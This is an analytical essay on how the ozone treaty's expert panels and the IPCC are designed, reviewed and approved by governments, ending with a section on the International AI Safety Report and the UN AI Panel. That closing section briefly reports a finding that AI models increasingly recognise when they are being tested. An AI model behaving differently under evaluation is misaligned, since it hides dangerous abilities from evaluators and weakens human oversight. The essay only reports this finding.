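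TEAP also pointed to its record, stating in April 2007 that, with one exception, it had never recommended a larger exemption than a country requested or the parties granted. Staying within a country's request is easy, and the second claim went out of date that September, when the parties cut the largest methyl bromide exemptions below the committee's figures. TEAP added that it had found its code of conduct harder to enforce with government employees and their consultants than with people from industry. This is its own account, but it is believable because an official may have helped write the application under review.

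The parties began to tighten the rules on conflicts of interest during the methyl bromide dispute. According to a 2004 working paper by the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, a committee member who had helped prepare an application, or who had a financial or professional interest in the result, had to stay out of all discussion of that application. Members declared their interests on forms that the committee's co-chairs kept.

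The parties spent much of 2004 reviewing these arrangements. The Ozone Secretariat's *Status of discussions on the issues before the ad hoc working group* (2004) shows that they had two rival sets of proposals on conflicts of interest. The United States also wanted the committee to disclose its assumptions, for example about plastic films that keep the gas in the soil, and to show that these assumptions were technically and economically sound.

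That November, in Prague, the parties adopted the new procedures in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I*. Applicants still had to justify their requests, but the committee now had to:

- explain its reasoning, and cite evidence when it proposed a cut;
- let the applicant reply with more information, and reassess the request;
- submit its standard assumptions to the parties for approval every year;
- set those assumptions aside if a country showed that its circumstances were different.

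The parties also told the committee to prefer candidates who had put more than one alternative to methyl bromide into practice. They required members to declare their interests but could not agree on the form of the declaration. In 2006 they replaced part of the code of conduct with new disclosure guidelines for TEAP and all its committees (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XVIII/19*). They revised both the guidelines and TEAP's terms of reference in 2012 (InforMEA, *Decision XXIV/8*, 2012).

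Anyone can now read members' declarations online. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Methyl Bromide TOC Members*, for instance, the committee's co-chair Marta Pizano states that she is an independent consultant who often works for the agencies that carry out the treaty's projects. Disclosure lets governments take a member's interests into account, but the methyl bromide committee's main problem was the lack of an opposing side, which disclosure cannot provide.

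The 2004 rules were fairer to applicants and made the committee's reasoning easier to check. But they also let governments that wanted exemptions help approve the technical assumptions behind the committee's advice.

### Who trusts the result

TEAP's method produces unusually relevant advice. Its members know which problems a factory will face, so plant managers as well as negotiators can use the findings. The method also makes the advice credible to other companies, which are more likely to believe engineers from industry than engineers from a university.

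People outside the industry have to take more on trust because they cannot see the discussions or any reviewers' comments. This did little harm with CFCs, because companies soon showed in practice that the substitutes worked. The results for methyl bromide substitutes depended on soil, pests, climate and the price of strawberries, so it was much harder for outsiders to tell honest disagreement from obstruction.

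The risk to legitimacy is partly geographical, because the companies and governments that can spare an expert are mostly in rich countries. Of the people who served on TEAP and its committees between 1989 and early 2007, 37 percent came from North America and 29 percent from Europe, but only 5 percent from South America and 4 percent from Africa. TEAP argues that its members earned trust in developing countries by working there as consultants on projects to replace ozone-depleting chemicals. Still, in 2004 the parties told the methyl bromide committee to aim to have about half of its members come from developing countries within two years.

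## Who controls the final text

The scientists who write an ozone assessment also decide its final wording. IPCC authors decide the final wording of their chapters, but governments must agree to every sentence of the Summary for Policymakers, the short text at the front that most officials and journalists rely on.

### The ozone science panel

The parties have little say over the science panel's text once they have written its terms of reference. The National Research Council found that all the ozone panels had "extreme autonomy". The science panel's co-chairs choose the lead authors, who work out a detailed outline and timetable, and other researchers in the field review the drafts.

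The lead authors, reviewers and other invited scientists settle the executive summary at the week-long closing meeting. They argue over wording much as delegates do at the IPCC, and many of them work for government agencies such as NASA. But they attend as scientists, so nobody can block a sentence on a government's behalf. The panel publishes the summary without asking the parties to approve it. Governments can question the panel's leaders at the parties' meetings but cannot amend the text.

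The scientists also decide how to explain their findings to others. The 1985 assessment had no executive summary. Later reports came with a carefully prepared summary, slides, talking points and a booklet of common questions that also answered misleading claims then in circulation.

This freedom makes the panel depend heavily on its leaders. Largely the same experts had led the assessments since 1981, and the Council attributes much of the panel's success to their skill. It also found that the ozone panels, and sometimes authors within one panel, described uncertainty inconsistently, which stricter rules might have prevented. TEAP has even fewer outside checks, since it publishes without government approval or peer review.

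### How the IPCC settles its summaries

IPCC reports go through more formal review. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors then prepare a final draft of the chapters and a first draft of the summary, which goes to governments for further comment. The most recent full assessment involved 782 authors and almost 200,000 review comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* (2025).

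Governments then meet to "accept" the chapters as a whole, without discussing the wording, and to "approve" the summary sentence by sentence until nobody objects. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* (2018) describes this final stage as the one exception to the process's scientific independence.

Approval does little to protect the credibility of the chapters. One chapter of the 2007 assessment wrongly predicted that the Himalayas would lose all their glaciers within about 25 years, and neither the reviewers nor the governments stopped it. After criticism of the error, the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures in 2010. The IPCC then adopted a process for correcting errors, new rules on sources not published in journals, and a conflict of interest policy.

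At an approval session, the scientists who lead the working group run the meeting and propose new wording. Delegates comment on each sentence, and the chapter authors explain the evidence and can refuse changes that the chapters do not support. In Berlin in April 2014, for example, the United States wanted Working Group III's summary to state that gases other than carbon dioxide made up about 25 percent of cumulative greenhouse gas emissions since 1970. An author replied that the literature did not support such a cumulative figure. Delegates agreed instead to say that these gases had made up about 25 percent of emissions each year, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) records.

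Governments can also refuse a sentence that the chapters do support. In Ritter (2014), *UN climate report balances science and politics*, Chris Field, an American ecologist who co-chaired Working Group II at the time, said scientists have a two-way valve for moving findings into or out of the summary, while governments have a one-way valve and can only move them out. Field thought this explained why IPCC findings always sound so cautious.

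### What approval changes

Field later helped to measure the effect. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts that governments received with the published versions of all eight summaries in the fourth and fifth assessments. Every summary grew, by 17 to 53 percent. In the fifth assessment, the average length rose from about 8,300 words to about 10,500.

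The team also classified all 886 changes to Working Group II's 2014 summary on impacts and adaptation. The authors made 598 of them before the session, in response to written comments, and these mostly improved the text's clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. The other 288 came during the session and were more often intended to make the text relevant to policy (15 percent of the purposes recorded, against 6 percent before the session) or to add examples.

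These results suggest that approval usually makes a summary more useful to governments. Field's valve therefore needs some qualification. Governments can block a sentence on their own, but they do also get material added, though only if the chapters contain it and the authors agree.

The study calls for caution because Field had co-chaired the group whose summary the team examined most closely, and the team judged the purpose of each change from its own knowledge of the session. Word counts also don't measure whether a longer passage tells the reader more, since a government that dislikes a finding may ask for more qualifications. An earlier study had concluded that approval often made summaries harder to read. Mach and colleagues left out chapter references, which distort the calculation, and found that scores on the same simple measure rose for half the summaries.

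Approval affected politically sensitive passages very differently:

| Passage in the fifth assessment | Words in the draft sent to governments | Words in the final summary |
|---|---|---|
| The apparent slowdown in warming in the years before 2013 (Working Group I) | 54 | 128 |
| How total past and future emissions determine warming (Working Group I) | 145 | 275 |
| The cost of climate change to the world economy (Working Group II) | 113 | 259 |
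| International cooperation on cutting emissions (Working Group III) | 677 | 233 |
| Box on the climate convention's aim of avoiding "dangerous" interference (synthesis report) | 156 | 0 |

The box did not have to be deleted. Working Group II had a box on the same subject, and governments approved it after long discussion, with a third more words. Mach and colleagues think the way scientists chair a session matters considerably. Passages mostly shrank when governments could not reach consensus, and the best-known case is the summary that Working Group III took to Berlin.

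### The figures removed in Berlin

The draft for Berlin sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups. It showed that emissions had begun to level off in industrialised countries and were growing quickly in upper-middle-income ones. The authors argued that researchers commonly grouped countries by income, and that income explained differences in emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed. Dividing countries into developed and developing would have hidden the poorest countries, whose emissions were still low.

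Several developing countries objected that income was only one of many relevant factors, that it left out historical emissions, and that sorting countries by their income at a single date biased the results. They also feared that negotiators would use the categories in the talks on a new climate agreement, which were due to conclude in Paris the following year. The existing treaty divided countries into two groups and placed heavier obligations on the richer one. The United States and other industrialised countries wanted to end this division, and the draft figures would have helped their case.

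A separate group discussed the problem over three days. The authors offered to remove the word "income" almost entirely and use four groups that were nearly the same, but several countries refused. On Friday evening Edenhofer, as co-chair, proposed deleting the figures. The summary lost three figures and part of a fourth, including one that grouped countries by region.

The group then failed to agree on replacement wording, so it deleted the paragraphs too. China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt opposed even keeping references to the relevant chapters, and governments removed two of the references. John Broome, a philosopher and one of the authors, recalled that it was 4:15 in the morning by then and that Saudi Arabia got its way completely on them, according to Climate Home News' *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report*.

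Removing every grouping of countries meant that the approved section showed which parts of the economy emissions came from but not which kinds of country. The objectors had a reasonable point that any grouping involves a choice. Germany's attempt to restore a sentence stating that ten countries produced about 70 percent of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry also failed.

Governments did not get every change they asked for. Saudi Arabia and other developing countries wanted to remove the finding that a good chance of staying below 2°C would require cutting global emissions by 40 to 70 percent by 2050. They called the numbers prescriptive. The authors kept them and added the equivalent figures for less ambitious goals. The numbers were probably easier to keep because they were global and did not imply how much any one country should do.

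### The argument that followed

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and IPCC lead author, complained that governments had insisted on changes for purely political reasons. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock, 2014) summarises his complaint and three articles that *Science* published on the subject in July 2014.

The political scientist David Victor and colleagues argued that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed were sound. Victor did not think anyone could fix this. He told National Geographic (2014) that intergovernmental bodies working by consensus handle politically difficult topics very badly, and suggested that people look more to national governments and national assessments. He also stressed that the full IPCC report still contained everything that governments had cut from the summary.

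Edenhofer would have liked agreement on more of the material, especially the evaluation of past climate policies, but he denied that the document had become a summary *by* policymakers. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, he maintained that the summary still rested firmly on the science.

In *Political implications of data presentation* (2014), Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, who had all been lead authors of the same report, opposed insulating the scientists from governments. They thought insulation would make the summary less relevant to policy, and that government approval was what set the IPCC's reports apart from the many other technical reports on climate change. They wanted scientists and governments to talk more, and earlier, about how governments would interpret the data.

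Victor, Edenhofer and Dubash agree on most of the facts, including that the surviving text was accurate. They disagree about whether authors could have avoided the deadlock by anticipating it. Working Group I's summary, approved the year before, gives Dubash and his colleagues some support. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a passage on cumulative emissions, which implies a limit, or "carbon budget", on how much carbon dioxide the world can still emit. *Changing climate change*, a study of how this idea entered IPCC reports, describes how the chapter's authors heard about the objections in advance and prepared their text sentence by sentence. Governments approved the passage, although it was one of the last to get through.

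Preparation may not have been enough in Berlin. The carbon budget applied to the whole world, but the income groups placed each country in a category just before negotiators discussed what to expect of that country. The authors had also rewritten much of the draft already, after governments commented in writing. I find Victor more persuasive on findings that compare countries, and Dubash and his colleagues more persuasive on most other subjects.

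### Why governments get a vote

The main argument for approval is that a government can't easily disown a text it has agreed to. According to a press release from Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, an article by Edenhofer and colleagues attributed much of the IPCC's authority to governments' acceptance of every word. In Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, Field called the process "a little jewel" because scientists learn whether their explanations work and governments help to shape a message they can use.

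Approval matters most to governments that distrust foreign experts. A country with few climate scientists can't check thousands of pages for bias, but its delegate can ask an author in public what a sentence is based on and reject the sentence if the answer isn't satisfactory. The delegate also goes home knowing the findings and having defended some of them.

But a government's agreement does not always last. Four governments refused to welcome the 1.5°C report two months after the IPCC's members approved its summary. A delegate's knowledge also does not necessarily reach other politicians. The 2025 study of the British public and members of Parliament found that both groups underestimated how soon global emissions would have to peak, though Britain had approved the summary containing that finding.

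The vote also gives small countries less influence than the rule suggests. Representatives of 107 of the IPCC's roughly 195 member governments attended the Berlin session. A large delegation can cover a side meeting and the main session at the same time and replace people when they get tired, while a delegation of one or two people has to choose which meeting to attend.

### Who writes the reports

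Approval also gives governments some protection when few authors come from their region. Developing countries complained in the IPCC's early years that they had too few authors. In the second assessment, published in 1995, authors from southern countries made up only 5.1 percent of the total in Working Group I and 25 percent in Working Group III, according to the National Research Council.

The IPCC responded by changing its rules and offering practical help:

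- Each working group must have a co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and chapters usually have a similar pair of coordinating authors.
- The IPCC translates its main documents into all six official UN languages.
- In 2008 it agreed to spend its Nobel Peace Prize money on scholarships for young climate scientists from developing countries.

By 2007 researchers considered these changes a success, but scientists in poorer countries still had less money and time for the work. Some experts there also thought that the reports neglected their countries' social and economic problems, which made the findings less relevant as well as less fair.

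More balanced leadership did not prevent the dispute in Berlin. Two of Working Group III's three co-chairs came from developing countries, Cuba and Mali, but some delegates still suggested that someone had manipulated the science for political purposes. Scientists take part as individuals, so a government that disagrees with their conclusions has no reason to feel bound by them just because one of the scientists is from that country.

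The ozone panels did less about representation than the IPCC. The National Research Council found travel money for experts from developing countries but no focused effort to train scientists there. For more than twenty years, one of the science panel's co-chairs has come from Africa. The Council thought that including researchers from laboratories around the world gave the panel enough legitimacy.

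Developing countries could accept this partly because they had other ways to protect themselves. In the 2007 negotiations on HCFCs, for example, they won concessions without changing the expert reports.

### A summary that governments rejected

Requiring governments to approve a summary can leave a report without one. In October 2025, governments met for five days to approve the summary of UNEP's seventh *Global Environment Outlook*, an assessment of the state of the environment by 287 scientists from 82 countries that ran to about 1,100 pages. Like the IPCC's summaries, it needed consensus, which governments failed to reach. According to e-mc2.gr's *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report*, the report was the first in the series to appear without a summary for policymakers.

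Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels, according to Taipei Times (2025). Witness Radio also lists Iran, Russia, Turkey and Argentina among the objectors, and plastics and eating less meat among the disputed subjects. Robert Watson, who co-chaired the assessment, told the BBC that a few countries had "hijacked the process". He said the United States had stayed away until the end, then joined by teleconference to announce it could not agree with most of the report.

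UNEP published the full report in December with the *Global Environment Outlook 7 Executive Summary*, which carried the names of its scientists. Governments had therefore blocked their own endorsement of the findings but not their publication. Watson continued to explain the findings to journalists. In Mongabay's *What would this scientist tell Trump?* (2025), he said that changing the world's energy system would be cost-effective, provided governments invested now.

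Watson had also used the other procedure, in which scientists settle their own summary, during his many years as co-chair of the ozone science panel. The 2025 *Outlook* resembled an ozone assessment in form, since the scientists settled its summary themselves and published it without government approval. But an ozone summary goes to treaty parties who asked for it and will discuss it at their next meeting. The *Outlook* was not tied to a treaty whose limits governments could change, so without their approval it lost its main claim on their attention.

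### What each procedure gains and loses

The ozone panel's procedure is better for credibility, because readers don't have to wonder what a government removed. The panel's work is salient because it answers questions the parties asked at the start. The procedure's legitimacy is more fragile, since a government that dislikes the text can only complain about it. The parties can tolerate this because they decide what action to take. A finding that HCFCs could be phased out by 2030 commits nobody until the parties vote, so they have little reason to fight over its wording.

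IPCC approval gives governments a fairer say and usually makes the summary more relevant to them. It also makes some scientists doubt the summary, and it can remove the information negotiators most need, such as which countries' emissions are growing. These drawbacks are greater because the IPCC's governments have no later vote on a common limit. The summary is the last text they control before others use it in the climate negotiations, and *The Politics of Approval*, a book chapter on approval sessions, argues that fully understanding the sessions requires considering the IPCC's relationship with the climate convention.

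## How much was due to the ozone problem itself

The ozone panels answered the parties' questions by the parties' deadlines, expressed options in the treaty's terms and drew on engineers from industry. Any of these features could have made them more influential than the IPCC. But the parties were dealing with a few chemicals from a small industry, and perhaps they would have acted even with much worse advice.

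The ozone panels and the IPCC differ in both design and subject, so comparing them cannot show how much of the panels' more direct influence on decisions was due to the ozone problem itself. Some narrower comparisons, in which either the problem or the design stayed roughly the same, give better evidence.

### A small industry with substitutes in sight

Five companies in four countries dominated world CFC production: DuPont and Allied Chemical in the United States, Hoechst in Germany, ICI in Britain and Atochem in France. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, contrasts this with greenhouse gases, which come from energy, housing, factories, farming and transport in every country. A government that wanted to control CFCs mainly had to deal with one branch of its chemical industry, whereas serious cuts in carbon dioxide affect almost every business and household.

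The first cuts in CFC use also came from products that people could easily give up. Soon after the warnings of the 1970s, American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and they could buy roll-on deodorants or pump sprays instead. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007), a legal scholar's comparison of the ozone treaty with the 1997 climate treaty, describes the 1978 ban on most CFC sprays as fast and cheap.

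The ban gave American companies a reason to want a treaty. They complained that European producers, who faced no such rule, had gained an unfair advantage. A senior executive at DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had once told a Senate panel that the ozone theory was "purely speculative", but in 1986 the company endorsed an international freeze. Sunstein thinks progress on substitutes, worries about public relations and the hope of outselling foreign rivals all probably contributed. DuPont also wanted as many countries as possible to join, so that competitors could not move production to countries outside the treaty.

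### What the United States expected to gain

Sunstein argues that American views of the national costs and benefits largely determined what happened to both treaties. He uses estimates from the time:

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the United States | $21 billion | Most likely $325 billion, within a range of $91 billion to $852 billion |
| Benefit to the United States if every party complied | $3,575 billion | Less than the cost, in some of the most influential studies |
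| Benefit to the United States if it acted alone | $1,373 billion | Relatively little |
| Vote in the US Senate | 80 to 2 in 1987, urging strong controls | 95 to 0 in 1997, against limits that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the economy |

The Montreal figures, in 1985 dollars, come from the US Environmental Protection Agency. The Kyoto costs come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer and vary mainly with how freely countries could trade emission permits.

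The agency calculated the Montreal benefits from health effects. It projected more than 5 million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 with a 50 percent cut in CFCs. The benefit came to about 170 times the cost, partly because the forecast runs so far ahead. Sunstein's rough estimate for the whole world, based on a 1997 Canadian study, stops at 2060 and gives benefits of about $1.1 trillion and costs of $235 billion, a ratio of nearly five to one. Sunstein acknowledges that the agency may have wanted a favourable result, but the treaty would still have been a bargain for the United States if the agency had overstated the benefits many times over.

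The United States had reasons both to act alone and to bring other countries into the treaty. The projections implied that American controls alone would reduce the ozone loss in 2050 from 15.7 percent to 10.4 percent. By 2100 they would make almost no difference, with a loss of 49 percent instead of 50, because other countries' emissions were growing. If every country joined the treaty, the loss in 2100 would be 1.2 percent.

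Under Kyoto, the United States expected to bear by far the largest cost of any country. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and its emissions had already fallen 30 percent below that. Germany promised an 8 percent cut when its emissions had already fallen 10 percent. European governments had been cautious about ozone but supported Kyoto, and the United States did the reverse. This is good evidence for Sunstein's explanation, because a general trust or distrust of scientific advice would have led each government to act the same way both times.

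By 2012 Sunstein was citing agreement among economists that the benefits of a sensible climate treaty would greatly outweigh its costs, according to Physics Today's *Does Reagan’s cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012). He argues that a gain for the world is not enough, because the United States would still have to see a gain for itself.

In *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”* (2008), a reply to Sunstein's article, Magraw criticised cost-benefit analysis as unreliable and thought that Sunstein had played down how different the two problems were, according to a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter. The second criticism supports the view that the problem itself mattered most.

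Sunstein's argument explains the two outcomes better than their timing. Americans faced much the same risk of skin cancer in 1980 as in 1987, yet their government did little about CFCs in the early 1980s. In 1982 members of its delegation to the ozone talks even indicated that they would not have banned CFC sprays in the 1970s had they known what they knew now. In 1987 White House budget officials opposed strong controls until the president's Council of Economic Advisers calculated that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost. Officials needed experts to recognize an interest the country already had, because that calculation depended on an estimate of future ozone loss that only atmospheric scientists could supply.

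### Whether ozone is a good model for climate policy

Grundmann wants people to "abandon loose talk" of learning from Montreal. He uses the distinction between tame and wicked problems that the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber made in 1973. A tame problem has a clear solution, and people can tell when they have reached it. A wicked problem, such as crime, has no agreed test of success, so governments can only manage it.

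Grundmann considers ozone loss a tame problem. Governments could either wait or control the chemicals, and success meant returning chlorine in the atmosphere to its earlier level. For climate change he lists twelve proposals, from nuclear power and carbon taxes to limits on population and the abolition of capitalism, and many of them contradict each other. Governments have agreed on temperature limits, but estimates of how much carbon dioxide they can still emit vary widely with the method. He concludes that no scientific advisory process could settle these disputes.

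Grundmann also objects to what he calls the linear model, the belief that knowledge naturally leads to action. Official accounts credit the Montreal Protocol to scientists speaking with one voice. Grundmann gives more of the credit to the spray-can ban, the available technology and the commercial interests of American producers.

Much of this is convincing, but the ozone problem looks easier in hindsight than it did at the time. TEAP's engineers helped show that industry could make far deeper cuts than the 1979 studies had suggested, so assessment was one reason the problem became easier to solve. Methyl bromide, which came under the same treaty, caused years of dispute.

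Developing countries played a role in the ozone treaty, contrary to another of Grundmann's claims. According to Sunstein, they made up more than half of the sixty or so countries at the 1987 meeting. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for over 90 percent of its CFCs. Developing countries obtained looser limits and the Multilateral Fund, which began with $400 million.

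Grundmann accepts that governments could divide climate change into smaller problems, such as cement, steelmaking or electricity, and measure progress on each, which is close to Parson's proposal for expert groups on particular industries. Grundmann's argument therefore counts strongly against copying the ozone system for climate change as a whole, but much less against using some of its methods on narrow technical questions.

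### An assessment with no treaty behind it

The 1985 ozone assessment can be compared with earlier ones, in which experts studied the same chemicals and the same threat without ending the deadlock. One of these, from 1982, was also international. The 1985 assessment had many more participants and a wider set of sponsors: WMO, UNEP, three US government agencies, the German environment agency and the British environment department. Because its own department was a sponsor, the British government, then a leading opponent of controls, would have found it hard to dismiss the work as American.

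The report, published in 1986, concluded that continued growth in CFC use would cause large ozone losses. The National Research Council considers it essential to the action governments took in 1986 and 1987. No treaty body had requested it, and there were no existing limits to adjust. Governments can therefore act on an assessment that nobody formally asked for, if it settles a question that is holding up a decision. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was also unrequested, but no comparable decision was waiting on it.

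Several other things changed at about the same time. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 percent since 1957, and the ozone hole drew public attention. DuPont changed its position in 1986. The Council itself attributes the 1987 agreement partly to changes in international politics and support from American industry.

The European Community and the United States still disagreed after the assessment came out. When the negotiations became serious in December 1986, France, Italy and Britain urged caution. The Community proposed a freeze and the United States a 95 percent cut. The treaty's 50 percent cut was a compromise, though scientists also expected it to keep ozone loss small. The assessment made it much harder to argue for doing nothing, but each side's industry still influenced how far that side would go.

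Sunstein also credits the Ozone Trends Panel, a NASA group that found ozone declining worldwide, with preparing the way for the treaty. The panel reported in 1988, after governments had signed, so it could only have influenced ratification and the later, tighter limits.

### Three panels under one treaty

The three ozone panels worked under the same treaty and on the same timetable, but the National Research Council found evidence of influence only for the science panel and TEAP.

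Design does not explain this pattern well. The effects panel followed the science panel's model on a smaller scale but had less influence. TEAP was influential, as the science panel was, but it worked quite differently from the other two, with private meetings and no peer review.

The Council thought the effects panel had a harder task. It had less experience to build on, and it had to cover subjects such as human health, crops and materials, whose experts had little knowledge in common. Research in some of these fields was also less mature.

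Another likely reason is that the parties no longer needed an answer to the panel's question. Estimates of future skin cancer had been central to the American case for a treaty in 1987, but American agencies had made them before the panel existed. Once governments had agreed to protect the ozone layer, they mainly had to decide how far and how fast to cut the chemicals that damaged it, and only the other two panels could help with that.

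The same difference appears within the IPCC. The Council found the methods of Working Group I, which covers physical science, especially effective where both scientists and policymakers recognise the key questions. It thought impacts and vulnerability were much harder to assess because the subject's boundaries are less clear.

These comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of design, because the panels studied different subjects. The Council's verdict on the effects panel also rests on an absence of evidence, and the panel's reports may have strengthened some ministers' resolve without anyone recording it. But a place in a treaty and a regular deadline were clearly not enough to make an assessment influential.

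### The joint report of 2005

In one case, the 2005 special report on ozone and climate, ozone experts worked under the IPCC's rules. The climate convention's annual conference first invited the IPCC and TEAP to write the report, which would cover HFCs and a related group of gases, perfluorocarbons. The parties to the Montreal Protocol then told TEAP to take part and asked for a single report by early 2005, according to *Relationship between efforts to protect the stratospheric ozone layer* (UNFCCC secretariat, 2003).

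Three members from the IPCC and three from TEAP formed a steering committee. The IPCC's bureau approved more than 100 authors, who followed IPCC procedures, including government approval of the summary, according to the Climate Change Science Program's *IPCC/TEAP Special Report on Safeguarding the Ozone Layer* (2004).

Arkema's Nick Campbell was one of many authors from industry. The IPCC's *Authors and Reviewers* (2005) also lists people from DuPont, Honeywell, Dow, 3M, Daikin and the air-conditioning manufacturer Carrier, as well as three TEAP co-chairs. A member of Greenpeace's European office was a review editor for one chapter. But the authors could use less of what the companies knew than TEAP could, because their instructions on production capacity limited them to publicly available information and ruled out any new assessment of future demand.

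The joint report gave emissions in carbon dioxide equivalent, the usual unit for climate policy. The ozone parties needed ODP tonnes, so they requested a supplement. *Technology and economic assessment panel* (Kuijpers 2005), published that November, converted the figures. Lambert Kuijpers, a TEAP co-chair who led this work with a colleague, had also been a main author of the joint report's technical summary. Much of the expertise was therefore the same, but the question and the units had changed.

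Kuijpers presented the findings to the parties in Dakar. UNFCCC's *Information on consideration by the Meeting of the Parties* (2006) gives the main points:

- Recovering chemicals from existing equipment and foams would have a relatively small effect on the ozone layer.
- Some measures were clearly achievable and worth their cost, particularly in refrigeration.
- Dealing with equipment at the end of its life would prevent the most emissions but generally cost more than plugging leaks.
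- An earlier cut in developing countries' use of HCFCs might be cheaper than any of these measures.

Several governments asked for more detail on costs, and 201 experts from 117 countries attended the July 2006 workshop, according to UNEP. The request on HCFCs and the faster 2007 phase-out followed. So governments had received TEAP's remark about early cuts almost two years before they acted on it.

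Climate negotiators received the same report, and their science body asked what the ozone parties had done with it. The negotiators had no schedule for a particular chemical to bring forward. When governments agreed to specific limits on HFCs in 2016, they put them in the Montreal Protocol.

The case suggests that an assessment made under IPCC rules can contribute to binding limits if its readers already have limits they can adjust and someone restates the findings in terms they use. It is only one case, and other interests also influenced the 2007 decision. The need for a supplement and a workshop does not show that IPCC procedures were slow, since the original question was mainly about the climate.

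### Diminishing returns

The science panel kept much the same structure and many of the same leaders for decades, but the National Research Council found that each new full report contributed less to decisions. The scientists first had to show that the problem was serious, then projected the effects of particular controls, and later mainly tracked whether the controls were working.

The Council had similar doubts about the IPCC. It found that the IPCC set its timetable without regard to how fast new knowledge appeared, and that the work took scientists away from research. It suggested shorter assessments that focus on how new data support or contradict earlier conclusions.

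Later ozone reports could still matter. In UNEP's text of their 2006 request to TEAP, the parties noted "with concern" the science panel's later date for recovery. A short update could probably have delivered that finding. Full reports became less valuable even though the panels' design hardly changed, which suggests that their influence depended heavily on how much governments still had to learn before deciding.

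### How far design mattered

The ozone problem itself probably accounts for most of the difference in influence between the ozone panels and the IPCC. Governments were willing to control CFCs because few companies made them, substitutes were coming and the most powerful country expected to gain enormously. Changing the IPCC's procedures would not have provided a cheap replacement for coal and oil in 1990, or persuaded the US Senate that Kyoto was worth its cost.

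The design of the assessments seems to have affected how soon governments acted, and how far they went afterwards, more than whether they acted at all. The wide sponsorship of the 1985 assessment made it harder for reluctant governments to reject the science. TEAP's findings supported deeper cuts, although by then companies were also working harder on substitutes. The 2005 supplement gave the climate figures in units that the parties could use.

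Some of the design also depended on the ozone problem. Parson lists narrow technical questions and members with opposing interests among the conditions for TEAP's success, and many subjects do not offer these. Governments could agree to let a two-thirds majority tighten the limits partly because the limits covered a small part of their economies. They would hardly have accepted the same rule for energy.

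These comparisons cannot quantify either share. None of them includes a panel like TEAP working on a problem as large as climate change, so the evidence does not show how much it could achieve on such a problem.

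## The AI assessment bodies that exist

Two international bodies assess AI for governments. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in 2023 and focuses on the risks of the most capable systems. The UN AI Panel, which the General Assembly set up in 2025, also covers AI's benefits and its effects on jobs, rights and culture. Neither is tied to a treaty. In that respect, both are more like the 1985 ozone assessment, which came before any binding controls, than the panels that later advised on tightening them.

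### The International AI Safety Report

Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, England, for the first global summit on AI safety. They agreed to support a report on the state of the science. The British government commissioned it and asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, to chair the work.

Bengio and a writing team draft the text, with a secretariat at what is now Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. A separate group of senior advisers to the first full edition included Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks AI could threaten humanity's survival, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of many such predictions.

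An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out in May 2024, just before a summit in Seoul. The first full report, with contributions from 96 experts, followed in January 2025, less than two weeks before a summit in Paris. It covers what general-purpose AI (systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task) can do, what risks it creates, and which techniques can reduce those risks. It does not recommend policies.

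The report soon had trouble keeping up with the field. It stopped taking in new research in early December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced that a model called o3 had done much better than earlier models on tests of programming and abstract reasoning, and Bengio had to add a note about the results. In October and November 2025 the team tried a quicker format, publishing two short "key updates", one on what the latest models could do and one on safeguards.

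The second full report appeared in February 2026, ahead of a summit in New Delhi. It had more than 100 contributors and focused more narrowly on emerging risks from the most capable systems. The report found, for example, that models had become more likely to recognise when someone was testing them, which makes dangerous abilities harder to discover before release.

### The UN AI Panel

Governments agreed to create a UN panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted at a UN summit in September 2024. They settled the details in resolution 79/325, which the General Assembly passed without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. They synthesise existing research and produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report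 a year, plus thematic briefs when they see a need. They may not cover military uses of AI.

The resolution also allows no more than two members to share a nationality or an employer, bars UN employees, and requires members to disclose any conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their term. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the Assembly had to approve the list.

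The United States, which had let the resolution pass in August, asked for a recorded vote on the list in February 2026. The Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian member, whose role at a state-owned bank it considered a possible conflict of interest.

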